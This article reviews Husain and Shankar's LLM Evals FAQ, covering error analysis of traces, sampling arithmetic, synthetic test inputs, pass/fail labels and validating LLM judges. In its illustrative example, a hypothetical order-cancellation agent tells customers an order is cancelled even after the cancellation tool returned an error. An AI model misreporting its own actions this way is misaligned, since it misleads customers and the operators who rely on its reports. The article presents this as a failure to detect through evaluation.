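# Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar's "LLM Evals FAQ"

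## What the FAQ is and what it means by evals

The "LLM Evals FAQ" is a free online document about testing products that run on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar compiled it from questions students asked them in a paid course. In the software industry, "evals", short for evaluations, are tests of AI systems. Husain and Shankar's method is to first review records of what the product did for its users, then choose what to test based on the faults in those records.

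Husain is a machine-learning engineer who now works on applied evals at OpenAI and, according to his blog, has worked at Airbnb and GitHub. He was an independent consultant when he wrote *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (2024), which the FAQ still recommends newcomers read first. The post opens with the claim that unsuccessful language-model products almost always share one root cause, the lack of a robust evaluation system. Shankar is a computer scientist who finished her doctorate at Berkeley in 2026 and holds a visiting post at Carnegie Mellon. AI Engineer's conference profile *Shreya Shankar* credits her with DocETL, an open-source system for analysing documents with language models, and with an interview study of how 18 practitioners keep machine-learning models working after release. She also did the research behind "criteria drift", people's tendency to change their standards as they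 look at more outputs.

Their course is called *AI Evals For Engineers & PMs* (PMs are product managers). A place in the cohort starting in late January 2027 costs $4,500, and according to the course page, the instructors' past and present employers are not involved. In the Lenny's Podcast episode *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders* (2025), the host, Lenny Rachitsky, called it the highest-grossing course on Maven, the platform that sells it. Shankar and Husain also wrote a book, *Evals for AI Engineers* (2026). The FAQ advertises the course throughout, with a 35% discount offer across the pages of the 2025 PDF and a 25% discount code between sections of the current web page. Readers can follow the method without buying anything, but Husain and Shankar have a financial interest in their argument that everyone needs evals.

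The FAQ first appeared at the start of July 2025. The PDF of 31 July, Husain and Shankar (2025), *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, has 38 questions and mentions "700+" students. By late November 2026, the web page was titled *AI Evals: Everything You Need to Know*, had 61 questions and mentioned "5,000+" students. In between, it was called *LLM Evals: Everything You Need to Know*, as a listing on Husain's blog shows. The version in Husain's blog feed of 30 September 2026 had 60 questions, and one about dashboards was added later. In July 2025, the answer to the first question, on what evals are, was only a set of links to three of Husain's older posts, but it is now an explanation with examples.

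At the top of both versions, Husain and Shankar warn that these are "sharp opinions about what works in most cases", not universal truths, and that readers should use their own judgment.

### Product evals and benchmarks

People use the word "evals" for two activities, which causes a good deal of confusion. Model benchmarks compare general-purpose models on shared tasks. *AI Evals* gives the examples of GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Terminal-Bench (work in a command-line environment) and MMLU (knowledge and reasoning across many subjects). Companies publish the scores when they release a model, and a team can use them to pick a promising model to build on. A product eval tests whether one specific AI product does what its makers want. It covers the model and everything the makers have put around it: the instructions in the prompt, the document search, the tools the model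 can operate, and the ordinary program code.

Husain and Shankar give the example of an agent that cancels customers' orders. Its product evals might check whether it picked the right order, and whether it waited for the cancellation tool to succeed before telling the customer the order was cancelled. A high score on GPQA Diamond, which includes physics questions, gives almost no information about whether the agent will do either, since the benchmark doesn't involve the shop's systems.

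For the same agent, a trace is the complete record of one interaction: the customer's messages, each call to a model or a tool, any documents the system fetched, and the final response. In one trace, the cancellation tool might return an error and the agent might still confirm the cancellation in its closing message. If this recurs in other traces, it is a failure mode, a specific way the product goes wrong. An evaluator is any automated check that scores an output. For this failure mode, a few lines of ordinary code would be enough to check for a successful tool result before the confirmation. It is harder to write code that checks whether the agent resolved the customer's problem, so a team may use an LLM judge for that, a language model prompted to decide whether an output passes or fails on a stated criterion.

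The method is a loop. Someone who knows the product reads traces, notes what went wrong, groups the notes into failure modes and counts them. Husain and Shankar call this error analysis. The team fixes the obvious faults immediately. It writes evaluators for important faults that persist, and compares any LLM judge with human labels before trusting it. Then it changes the product, runs the evaluators again to see whether the change helped, and goes back to reading traces.

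### Whether a team needs this at all

Husain and Shankar write that in their own projects they have spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation. The figure is the same in both versions, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted it when he recommended the FAQ on his blog in July 2025. It is based only on their experience, and they do not list the projects or explain how the hours were counted. They regard evaluation as a part of development, much like debugging, and expect most of the effort to go into understanding failures, with a smaller share going into building automated checks. The figure therefore includes work such as spending a day finding out why an assistant booked the same customer twice.

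The FAQ also gives a minimum of 30 minutes spent reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. In a forty-hour week, 60–80% is 24 to 32 hours, while half an hour is a little over 1%. A team deciding whether to start should probably look at the 30-minute minimum, because the 60–80% figure describes what two specialists did on their projects and is not evidence that a typical product needs as much.

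The best-known objection to evals is that the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's successful coding agent, was rumored in 2025 to do none. According to Rachitsky on Lenny's Podcast, one of the lead engineers had said that they went by "vibes", using the tool and judging whether it felt right. Shankar granted that this can work, but said that the team was building on models that colleagues had already tested on many coding benchmarks. She added that people who use their own product all day and report every oddity to its developer are doing a kind of error analysis, even if they don't call it that. She admitted that she did not know what the team actually did. Husain said that coding agents are a special case because the developer is also the user and the expert, and so can do in one step what other teams must do separately. Doctors, by contrast, will not spend their days collecting bad advice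 from a clinical assistant in order to improve it. He also doubted that many teams who claim to use their own product do so intensely enough.

Later accounts partly support both sides. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Code began with fast iteration on feedback from employees and outside users. The team later added evals, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, then for more complex behaviour such as over-engineering. Anthropic also said that teams without evals often reach a breaking point when users report that an agent feels worse after a change and the team can only guess whether they are right. But the Claude Code team still relies on daily use. It told Willison in July 2026 that new features go to Anthropic's employees first, and that only the ones that employees keep using are released to everyone else. So teams can develop a product a long way with expert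 users before they need formal evals. This supports the objectors, but only for teams whose builders resemble their customers.

Other developers rely on the next model. They argue that if a product misbehaves because it runs on an old model, an upgrade may remove many of its faults at once, without anyone labelling anything. There is some evidence for this. Willison's interview also records that the Claude Code team had recently cut its system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, by 80%, and that long lists of prohibitions can now make results worse. Some of the work of correcting older models has evidently lost its value. Husain and Shankar answer that a team should not treat a change of model as its main way to improve without evidence that the model is the problem. A team that measured nothing beforehand cannot tell whether the new model helped, and prompts tuned for one model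 may work badly with the next.

There are also faults that a more capable model would not fix. Husain and Shankar often teach with anonymised traces from Nurture Boss, an assistant for apartment managers. In one, which Husain reads aloud in the interview *How to Master AI Evals*, the assistant promises a prospective tenant a "virtual tour". The property offered only in-person tours, and the system scheduled one of those. A stronger model would make the same promise unless its instructions or tools indicated that virtual tours were unavailable, and someone has to notice that this information is missing before they can add it. The FAQ gives roughly this reason why its method should outlast present models. Even a perfect model cannot read its makers' minds, so they must still verify that it is solving the right problem.

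The founder of AgentOps, a start-up that raised venture capital to sell evals, makes a more hostile objection, aimed at eval vendors. In *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*, he argues that most AI products need "logging, QA, and taste" (QA is quality assurance, the ordinary checking of software before and after release). Vendors offer generic scores for relevance or toxicity, but he says teams lack expertise on their own products, which no vendor has. He gives the example of a consumer-goods company that wanted to try out product ideas on simulated customers. The useful test, in his view, was to give real people and the simulated customers the same survey and compare their answers with a standard statistical test, for which a spreadsheet would have been enough. He calls the sellers "Merchants of Complexity" and says they use courses, e-books and talks to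 persuade engineers that they need an expert's framework, then earn their money from logging software.

He mentions courses, so his charge also applies to Husain and Shankar. Their practical advice is surprisingly close to his, however. They too reject generic scores, and Husain says in the *How to Master AI Evals* interview that a plain text file is enough for logging. Shankar said a product usually ends up with only four to seven LLM judges, because a better prompt removes most failure modes. They still disagree with him about whether ordinary product sense needs a named procedure and a vocabulary. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Husain and Shankar sell a course and AgentOps sells logging.

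Shankar replied on Lenny's Podcast that the two camps mostly agree, and that the quarrel comes from narrow definitions and bad experiences. Some people take "evals" to mean only unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for individual functions. Others set up an LLM judge, realized late that it did not match their own judgment, and turned against evals altogether. Shankar's own definition also includes reading data regularly, tracking users' thumbs-up ratings, and running A/B tests, which compare a metric between users given different versions of a product. She disagreed with people who think A/B tests on business metrics are sufficient, because many teams run them too early, based on guesses about what matters, and discover when they later read the data that the real errors were different.

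This reply works partly by defining evals broadly. If paying close attention to one's product counts as doing evals, then almost every competent team does them, and Husain's "everyone needs evals" is hard to deny but not very informative. The more informative claim is that a team should follow the FAQ's particular procedure of sampling traces, writing notes, counting failure modes and building evaluators for the persistent ones. The case for that is strong when the builders are unlike the users, such as tenants or patients, and weaker when a small group of programmers is making a tool for themselves.

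By 2026 the complaint had shifted from missing evals to useless ones. In *Eval Theatre*, a blog post on product management, Steve (2026) describes test suites that have never caught anything or influenced a decision. In his example, a score rises by 0.03 to 0.74, but the team cannot explain either number and would not have changed its plans if the score had fallen. He thinks such suites are now very common in serious AI products, though he bases this on a summer's reading rather than a survey. He also relays a more measured criticism from Kiriti Badam, who has shipped more than fifty AI products for businesses with Aishwarya Naresh Reganti. Badam says it is very hard to build a test set that covers all the ways customers will use a product. In their O'Reilly article, *Evals are not all you need*, Reganti and Badam therefore call for signals from live use and a feedback loop alongside any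 pre-release estimate of quality.

As a remedy, Steve suggests asking several questions about any eval suite. Two are whether someone checked its judges against human labels and whether an expert in the subject shaped it. The easiest to answer is whether the score drops when the team brings back a fault it has already fixed. For the cancellation agent, that would mean restoring the version that confirmed cancellations too early and running the evaluators again. The last is whether the team can name a decision that changed because of a result, such as holding back a release.

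In the current FAQ, Husain and Shankar describe a dashboard whose combined score rises from 3.2 to 3.7 in a week, though nobody can tell what improved for users. They call such dashboards "usually performative". They also advise teams to run an evaluator less often, or retire it, once every example passes, unless the check costs almost nothing or the failure it guards against would be expensive.

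## Finding failures by reading records of use

An evaluator is useful only if it checks for a fault that the product has. To find these faults, Husain and Shankar rely on error analysis, which they rank in *AI Evals* as the most important activity in evals. Husain says in *A pragmatic guide to LLM evals for devs* that machine-learning engineers have worked this way for decades, and that the method borrows from grounded theory, in which social scientists develop categories from interviews and field notes instead of starting with a hypothesis.

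### From notes to counts

The team gathers a set of traces, at random to begin with. An expert in the subject then reads each trace and writes a free-form note on anything that looks wrong, a step called open coding. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, also ask the expert to mark each trace as a pass or fail and give a reason, even for the passes. The note should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand. For example, "promised a virtual tour, but this property only offers tours in person" is detailed enough, while "bad answer" is too terse. The expert doesn't use a checklist of standard errors such as "hallucination" or "toxicity", because people checking items off a list can overlook problems outside it.

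The notes also cover faults that have nothing to do with the model. If a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reader records the missing link, even if nobody built a way for the agent to fetch one. The reader leaves the cause for later. Husain and Shankar have found that people write better notes and get through more traces when they don't stop to diagnose each fault. Much of the diagnosis would be wasted, since the team has not yet decided which faults to fix.

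The FAQ advises beginners to note only the first failure in each trace. The podcast How I AI gives an example from Nurture Boss, the apartment-leasing assistant. A user opened with "What's up to four month rent?", and the assistant took this as a question about rent specials when it should have asked what the user meant. That misreading affected the rest of the conversation. A reader who logged every later reply that missed the point might record several faults that a single fix would remove.

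Recording only the first failure in each conversation distorts the counts. Suppose the assistant fails to hand over to a human in 20 of 100 conversations, and half of those 20 had already gone wrong earlier. A reader who stops at the first failure will count 10 handoff failures instead of 20. Faults that tend to come late in a conversation will look rarer than they are until the team fixes the early ones and counts again. Husain and Shankar allow readers to tag every independent failure where feasible, and doing so is probably worth the time for a fault like a missed handoff.

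The expert then groups similar notes into categories (axial coding) and counts the traces in each. Husain and Shankar suggest fewer than ten main categories. A language model can propose the first grouping, but the expert has to check it. In their example, a model puts "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues", although the faults need different fixes.

Nurture Boss is also their main example of the whole procedure. Its developers used to change a prompt, try a few inputs and release the change if the results looked good. According to Husain (2025), in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, the founder's team then built a simple viewer that showed each conversation next to a box for notes. After annotating dozens of conversations, the team used a model to help group the notes and a spreadsheet to count them. Three categories made up over 60% of all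 problems: awkward conversation flow, failure to hand over to a human, and trouble with rescheduling, mostly with handling dates. When users said things like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now", the assistant failed 66% of the time. The team wrote tests for these requests and worked on the problem, and the success rate rose from 33% to 95%.

Husain does not say how many date requests either percentage is based on, or whether the 95% comes from live conversations or the team's own tests. The first percentage may be based on few requests. If only 12 conversations involved dates and the assistant handled 4 correctly, its true success rate could have been anywhere from about 10% to 65%. A rise to 95% would still be a clear improvement, provided the requests were equally hard before and after. The case is good evidence that reading conversations can reveal a serious fault that informal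 testing had missed, but it cannot show that this procedure works better than another, since there was no comparison. The team also did not follow the advice to rely on a single expert, at least at first. According to the notice announcing *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, the work went quickly because several developers annotated in parallel.

### Why the standards come after the reading

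Free-form notes are slow, but Husain and Shankar argue that writing a rubric, a detailed list of criteria for a good answer, and checking traces against it can get in the way at this stage. For instance, a company might have a policy that its support agent passes refund requests to a human. An agent that followed the policy perfectly would pass the rubric every time, and the company might find out only from real conversations that customers hate the process.

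Their main evidence is a study that Shankar led, *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). It presents EvalGen, a tool that helps people create evaluators. GPT-4 reads the prompt under test and suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate evaluators for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for a model. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate whose verdicts best match the user's marks.

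Nine practitioners who had built on language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. The supplied task was to extract up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require this only of most entities. Shankar and colleagues named this change of standards "criteria drift". Another problem was that participants needed criteria to grade outputs but worked out those criteria by grading. One participant who had skipped straight to the criteria said afterwards that the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples first.

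They also compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses criteria and evaluators without human input. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's 4 evaluators caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's 9 caught 49%, and both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On 84 summaries of medical calls, each set caught only a third of the bad outputs, but EvalGen used 3 evaluators and SPADE used 5. This suggests that having a person choose the criteria can produce a smaller and sometimes better set of evaluators. But the researchers chose the criteria and graded the outputs themselves, and the comparison doesn't test whether criteria drift.

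The evidence for drift therefore comes from nine people working for under an hour, mostly on a task that was not their own. Shankar and colleagues did not test whether the participants would have settled on fixed standards with more time, but they doubt it because the participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied the same change in more detail in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users to write criteria for three tasks in their field, first from the prompt alone and again after reading three model answers. Five language models did the same. Here too, people revised and added criteria once they had seen answers. From the prompt alone, the dietitians set precise professional standards, such as recommending cereals with less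 than 20% of the daily value for added sugar, but none wrote a criterion about whether the answer was easy to understand. After reading the answers, they wrote an average of 4.2 such criteria each. The criteria from experts, lay users and models also became more alike, because all of them picked up features that the answers happened to contain, such as clear headings and lists. The models' criteria rarely covered anything that was missing from the answers.

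Szymanski and colleagues therefore wonder how much of the drift comes from people discovering what they want and how much from overfitting, which means fitting their standards too closely to a few examples. They advise experts to write criteria before seeing any output, which is nearly the opposite of the FAQ's advice. Neither side has shown that its order leads to better evaluators, and three answers are far fewer than the 30 to 100 traces that Husain and Shankar have in mind. A team could easily do both by having its expert spend ten minutes listing the professional requirements, put the list away while reading traces, and then check it for any requirements they had forgotten.

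### How many traces are enough

In July 2025, Husain and Shankar recommended reviewing at least 100 traces. They now suggest collecting roughly 100 diverse traces and having a person annotate at least 30 before an AI agent searches the rest for similar failures. They keep the agent out of the first 30 because its guesses could bias the person's judgment. The person then accepts or rejects each of the agent's suggestions. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, say that people no longer have to read all 100 in sequence. That page has a revision date of 1 September 2026, about ten weeks after Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, presented a tool for working with an agent this way. Another answer in the current FAQ still recommends reviewing at least 100, so the advice is not quite consistent.

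In both versions, the stopping point is theoretical saturation, when new traces no longer reveal new failure modes or change the existing ones. The suggested numbers of traces are rules of thumb, but we can calculate how likely a sample of a given size is to miss a failure. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* randomly chosen traces contain no example is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

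| Share of conversations with the failure | Chance of missing it in 30 traces | In 100 traces | In 300 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 3% | 40% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 5% |

Thirty traces are enough to find the failures that users encounter very often, and 100 will usually reveal any failure that affects 3% of conversations. A team would need about 300 to find a failure that affects 1%. Finding every failure is less likely. If a product has ten unrelated failure modes, each in 3% of conversations, there is a 39% chance that 100 traces miss at least one. A reader may also see a failure once and dismiss it as a fluke. The chance of seeing a particular 3% failure at most once in 100 traces is 19%.

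Saturation has similar limits. If a reviewer reads thirty random traces in a row and finds nothing new, undiscovered failures could still occur in up to about 10% of conversations. That rate may be acceptable for a recipe app but not for a product that gives medical advice.

The formula assumes random sampling, which Husain and Shankar recommend mainly at the start. As a team learns more, it can group traces by content and take some from each group, or look at extremes such as very slow responses. It can also read the traces that an evaluator flags or that users complain about. These methods find some rare failures much faster, but an evaluator tends to flag the kinds of problem it was built to detect, and many users never complain. Targeted sampling also distorts failure rates. If an agent finds 15 examples of a fault that affects 1% of conversations, and the team adds them to 85 random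 traces, the fault will seem to affect about 16%. Husain and Shankar advise keeping some random traces in every batch so that unexpected failures can still appear. To estimate how common a failure is, a team should count only the random traces.

Husain and Shankar suggest repeating the exercise with at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks and after any major change, and reviewing 10 to 20 unusual traces a week in between. Their minimum set-up calls for reviewing 20 to 50 outputs in half an hour. At that pace, 100 traces would take one to two and a half hours.

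### Test inputs written by a model

A new product has no users and so no traces. Husain and Shankar recommend starting with synthetic data, which are test inputs written by a language model. A model asked only for test queries tends to produce generic, repetitive ones, so they advise the team to first choose a few dimensions along which real requests would vary, based on where it expects failures. For a recipe app, these could be dietary restriction (vegan, gluten-free or none), cuisine (Italian, Asian or comfort food) and complexity (simple request, multi-step or edge case). A tuple combines one value from each dimension, such as (vegan, Italian, multi-step). The team writes 20 tuples by hand to understand the problem better, and a model then generates more. A separate prompt is used to turn each tuple into a natural request, because separating the two steps makes the phrasing less repetitive.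 The team runs the requests through the actual product and reads the resulting traces as it would traces from real users.

The recipe example has only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, so writing 20 different tuples by hand would leave only 7 for the model to add. The method saves more work on a larger grid. For Rechat, which makes software for estate agents, Husain used four features, four scenarios and four types of customer, which gives 64 combinations. A team can generate every combination and have a model filter out the implausible ones, which guarantees that rare cases are included. This works well when most combinations make sense. When many are impossible, Husain and Shankar would ask the model for tuples directly, although these tend to be generic and miss rare scenarios.

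The last step goes wrong in their own example, where the vegan, Italian, multi-step tuple becomes a request for a "dairy-free lasagna recipe" to prepare the day before. A dairy-free lasagna can contain beef, so an evaluator that relied on the "vegan" label would fail an assistant that correctly answered the request with a beef recipe. The mistake is in the July 2025 version and was still there in November 2026, so it seems easy to overlook.

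Husain's field guide tells teams to verify that each query triggers the intended scenario. For example, a query meant to find no matching homes should return none when the team runs it. His sample code for Rechat, however, checks the property listings before the model writes the query, so the finished query also needs a check in case it departs from those listings. He also recommends using real addresses, schedules and business rules, and having the model write only the users' side, so that the test data does not contain the model's version of a good answer.

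A team cannot learn how common a failure is from synthetic data, even when the data is well made. Husain and Shankar warn that synthetic data is often unrealistic for specialised documents such as medical records, for languages with little training data, and for groups of users whom models misrepresent. When privacy rules keep a team from reading real traces, they treat synthetic data as a last resort, after asking some customers for permission, working with experts who have access, or removing the sensitive details. Ordinary users are also hard to imitate. A model asked to write a tenant's question about short leases would be unlikely to write "What's up to four month rent?"

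### Writing evals before features

If a team has to read traces to learn what can go wrong, it can hardly write its evaluators first. Husain and Shankar therefore generally advise against eval-driven development, which means writing a feature's evaluators before building it. Programmers who write tests first usually know what the correct output is. But when a model drafts an email, thousands of drafts could be right, and the model can fail in ways nobody predicted. They expect teams that guess at failures in advance to waste effort on ones that don't matter. They make an exception for rules where success is clear in advance, such as "never mention competitors".

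Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, recommends eval-driven development by name. It points out that two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in edge cases, and that writing an eval makes them settle the question. A team that waits too long to write evals has to work out its success criteria from a live system. Anthropic also builds features that depend on what models may be able to do in a few months. Its evals for these features start with low pass rates, and when a new model arrives, the scores quickly show which features it can support.

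The two sides are closer in practice than this sounds. Anthropic also tells teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, to check bug reports and support requests, and to read transcripts regularly. It recommends writing evals in advance for planned capabilities, while Husain and Shankar mostly object to writing them for imagined faults.

Nurture Boss's two kinds of failure show where each approach fits. A request to see an apartment on July 4th, 2026 has one correct interpretation, and anyone building a scheduling assistant could have written test requests like it before launch. The team might then have found its trouble with dates before its users did, so the FAQ's "Generally no" seems too strong for requirements like that. But when a user says "I'm confused", it is not obvious whether the assistant should explain again or bring in a human. The founder had to read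 real conversations and decide case by case before anyone could write an evaluator for it.

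## Pass/fail labels and automated judges

Husain and Shankar recommend scoring each output as pass or fail on the failure mode a team has chosen to track. They prefer this to a 1–5 rating (a Likert scale), which engineers often favor because it seems to carry more information and to register gradual improvement. They argue that reviewers disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and choose the middle of the scale when a decision is hard, and that a team needs more examples to detect a change in ratings. Pass/fail labels are also faster to give.

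The expert's critique, the written reason for each verdict, explains what the label leaves out. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Husain (2024) gives the example of an assistant that cancels a flight as the user asked. The expert passes it but writes in the critique that failing to ask for confirmation first was a "critical oversight". Another expert could easily have failed it for that. Pass/fail labels don't make such decisions easier, but they force someone to decide what counts as a pass, and the critique records why.

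Husain and Shankar suggest tracking gradual progress by splitting a quality into several checks. For example, a team can list five facts that an answer should contain and check for each one, instead of rating the answer's factual accuracy from 1 to 5. If four are present, the developers can see which one is missing, which a rating of 4 would not show them.

### Whether ratings need more examples

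The claim about sample size holds only if ratings are noisy. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution, a reviewer can score it exactly, and half the outputs are good enough to pass. Replacing each score with a pass or fail then keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the statistical efficiency, because the label discards how far an output is from the passing threshold. A team would need about 157 labels to detect a small improvement as reliably as it could with 100 exact scores. The loss grows as the product improves. When 90% of outputs pass, the labels keep only 34% of the efficiency, so the team needs nearly three times as many labels as exact scores.

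Real reviewers make errors in their ratings. If only a share *r* of the variation in their ratings reflects real differences between outputs, the ratings have a share *r* of the efficiency of exact ratings. Error-free pass/fail labels are more efficient than the ratings when *r* is below 0.64. Pass/fail labels contain errors too, so in practice *r* would have to be even lower for them to be more efficient.

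People's ratings can fall on either side of this line. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated model responses, and the correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.967. With reviewers this consistent, ratings would need fewer examples than pass/fail labels. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students score 150 items from six benchmarks. On a 0–5 scale, the average of all twelve had a reliability of 0.957, which implies about 0.65 for one student alone. For open-ended chat answers, the same calculation gives about 0.43. A product team usually has one reviewer, so Husain and Shankar could well be right about judgments like these.

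The calculation also applies only if the quality being measured is continuous. Whether an agent waited for the cancellation tool to succeed, for example, is a yes-or-no question, so a 1–5 rating would add only noise.

### Which scale suits a model

The choice of scale also matters when a language model does the grading. Recent studies have mixed results on whether fewer grades are better, and few of them change only the scale. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, measured agreement between model judges and human graders on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts each grade equally. Moving from three grades to two raised agreement from about 0.55 to about 0.73. But if the grades were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.33 with three grades and 0.5 with two, so most of the gain could come from having fewer ways to disagree.

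*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions, first had models score answers along a few abstract dimensions. The correlation between judges was 0.35, and it rose to 0.82 when they used a checklist fixed in advance for each question. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports a similar result for human raters, who agreed more after researchers broke Likert rubrics into narrow yes/no criteria. In both cases the criteria became more specific when the scoring changed, so the results support Husain and Shankar's practice of writing several narrow checks but don't show that two grades are better than five for the same question.

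Other results favour finer scales. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten models to rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences and compared the results with human ratings on a 1–7 scale. The models' average error was 0.44 points when they used a 0–1 or 0–100 scale and 0.55 when they used 1 to 7 or −3 to 3. Part of the difference is probably due to the −3 to 3 scale, on which the models overrated toxicity. Li and colleagues found that models matched people best on a 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10. Neither study tried pass/fail on the same items, although Li and colleagues cite older research in which people rated text more consistently on fine scales than on binary ones.

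The grocery company Instacart made the comparison on its customer support chatbot. Wu's *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* describes a system that answers true/false questions about each support conversation, such as whether the chatbot's replies fit what the customer said earlier. Wu writes that true/false scoring was more consistent than a 1–10 scale and closer to human judgment, but gives no figures for the comparison. The best results came from a debate in which one model criticised the chatbot as a customer, another defended it, and a third decided. This method was nearly perfect at judging professionalism and over 90% accurate on questions that required knowledge of Instacart's business. Conciseness was still difficult to judge, because people disagree about it and the models were stricter than people. Instacart kept that score only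 as a rough way to detect large changes.

### Combining checks into one number

When a team has many separate checks, managers will often ask for a single figure. *AI Evals* suggests a pass-all rate, the share of examples that pass every check. This is easy to understand, but it falls as the team adds checks. If five checks each pass 95% of examples and their failures are independent, the pass-all rate is 0.95⁵, or 77%. With ten checks it is 60%. The rate also depends on how much the failures overlap. For the five checks, it could be as low as 75% if no example fails more than one check, or as high as 95% if the same examples fail every check.

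A team that adds a sixth check may therefore see its score drop even though the product hasn't changed. Husain and Shankar warn that scores from different versions of an eval set may not be comparable, and they prefer product metrics such as customer retention for long-term tracking. The team could also recompute the new score using only the old checks. For release decisions, Husain and Shankar suggest one pass-all rate for failures that should block a release and another for failures the team can tolerate.

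Automated judges' mistakes accumulate in the same way. If each of five judges wrongly fails 5% of good outputs, and their errors are independent, about 23% of flawless outputs will fail at least one check.

### Who decides what passes

For most small and medium-sized companies, Husain and Shankar recommend a single expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator". This might be a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. The expert can take advice but makes the decision alone, so the team doesn't stall over conflicting labels. Husain and Shankar suspect that a product that needs five experts to judge one interaction is trying to do too much. They also advise against sending error analysis to an outside labelling firm, because the people who build the product then learn little from its failures. They don't object to hiring outside experts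 to join the process, as AnkiHub did when it hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate its medical content.

Appointing one expert removes visible disagreement, but some of the uncertainty behind it remains. Google's Chrome for Developers guide, *Build an expert judge*, accepts one expert as a starting point but warns that the judge will inherit that person's biases. With two people a team can spot disagreements, and with three it can take a majority vote, which the guide calls the gold standard. A single expert can also be inconsistent. Husain worked with Phillip Carter, the expert at Honeycomb, on a judge for an assistant that turns plain-English requests into data queries. When Carter read the judge's critiques, he realised that he had been treating some edge cases inconsistently.

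Larger organisations may need several annotators anyway, and Husain and Shankar tell them to measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each pass 80% of outputs and agree on 85%. If they labelled at random at those rates, they would both pass 64% and both fail 4%, and so agree on 68%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.53. In a set of 200 outputs, each reviewer would fail 40, but only 25 of those failures would be the same outputs, so the 85% figure overstates how well they agree on failures.

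The annotators should label the same examples independently before they discuss them. They should then look for the part of the rubric that caused each disagreement, rewrite it and relabel the affected examples. An expert settles any disagreements that remain. A team with only one expert could ask that expert to relabel 50 old outputs without seeing their earlier verdicts. If the expert changes five of them, they agree with their own earlier verdicts only 90% of the time, so it makes little sense to demand 98% agreement from a model.

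### Testing a judge against human labels

*AI Evals* recommends using ordinary code wherever it can determine whether an output passes. If an assistant is supposed to create a contact, a test can check that the database contains exactly one matching record, without any human labels. An LLM judge takes more work because the team needs 100 to 200 human labels for each failure mode and then has to maintain the judge.

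Husain and Shankar recommend that each judge check for one failure mode, and say the most common mistake is to ask one judge to catch many kinds of error. A judge's answers are easier to match with human labels on a question such as "did the assistant hand over to a human when it had to?" than on a question about overall quality. This is a change from *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, in which Husain began with one judge of whether the output was good and added specialised judges later if the errors warranted them.

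The team divides its labelled examples into three sets. The training set (10–20%) supplies examples for the judge's prompt. The team uses the development set (40–45%) to compare the judge's verdicts with the labels and improve the prompt. It keeps the test set (40–45%) for one final check, because a prompt revised many times to suit the development set may do worse on new examples.

Husain and Shankar would also like 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails in both the development and test sets. Each set therefore needs at least 60 examples. Since each holds at most 45% of the total, the team needs at least 60/0.45, or about 133 labels, so their lower figure of 100 is too small. Having 50 of each kind would take about 222. Finding enough failures may be harder than labelling them. If a failure occurs in 3% of conversations, a reviewer would have to read about 2,000 random traces to find 60 failures,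 30 for each set, so most teams will have to search for failures instead of sampling at random. Searching with an early version of the judge would favour the failures it already detects and make it look better than it is.

A judge may disagree with the expert because it lacks context or because the labels are bad. Wu describes a customer who reports that "the shopper said my card was declined" and names a digital wallet. Instacart's shoppers pay with company cards, so a reply about the customer's wallet would not address the problem, but a judge could recognise this only if it had been given that information. Tuning the prompt with software cannot supply missing context or fix bad labels, so Husain and Shankar advise reading some disagreements by hand first.

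Husain and Shankar measure the judge with two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it catches, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good outputs that it passes. A useless judge can still have high overall agreement with the expert. If 10% of outputs fail, a judge that passes everything agrees 90% of the time. At Honeycomb, Husain's judge reached over 90% agreement with Carter after three rounds of revision. Husain used overall agreement there because about half the examples were failures. He doesn't give a separate figure for examples held back from the revisions.

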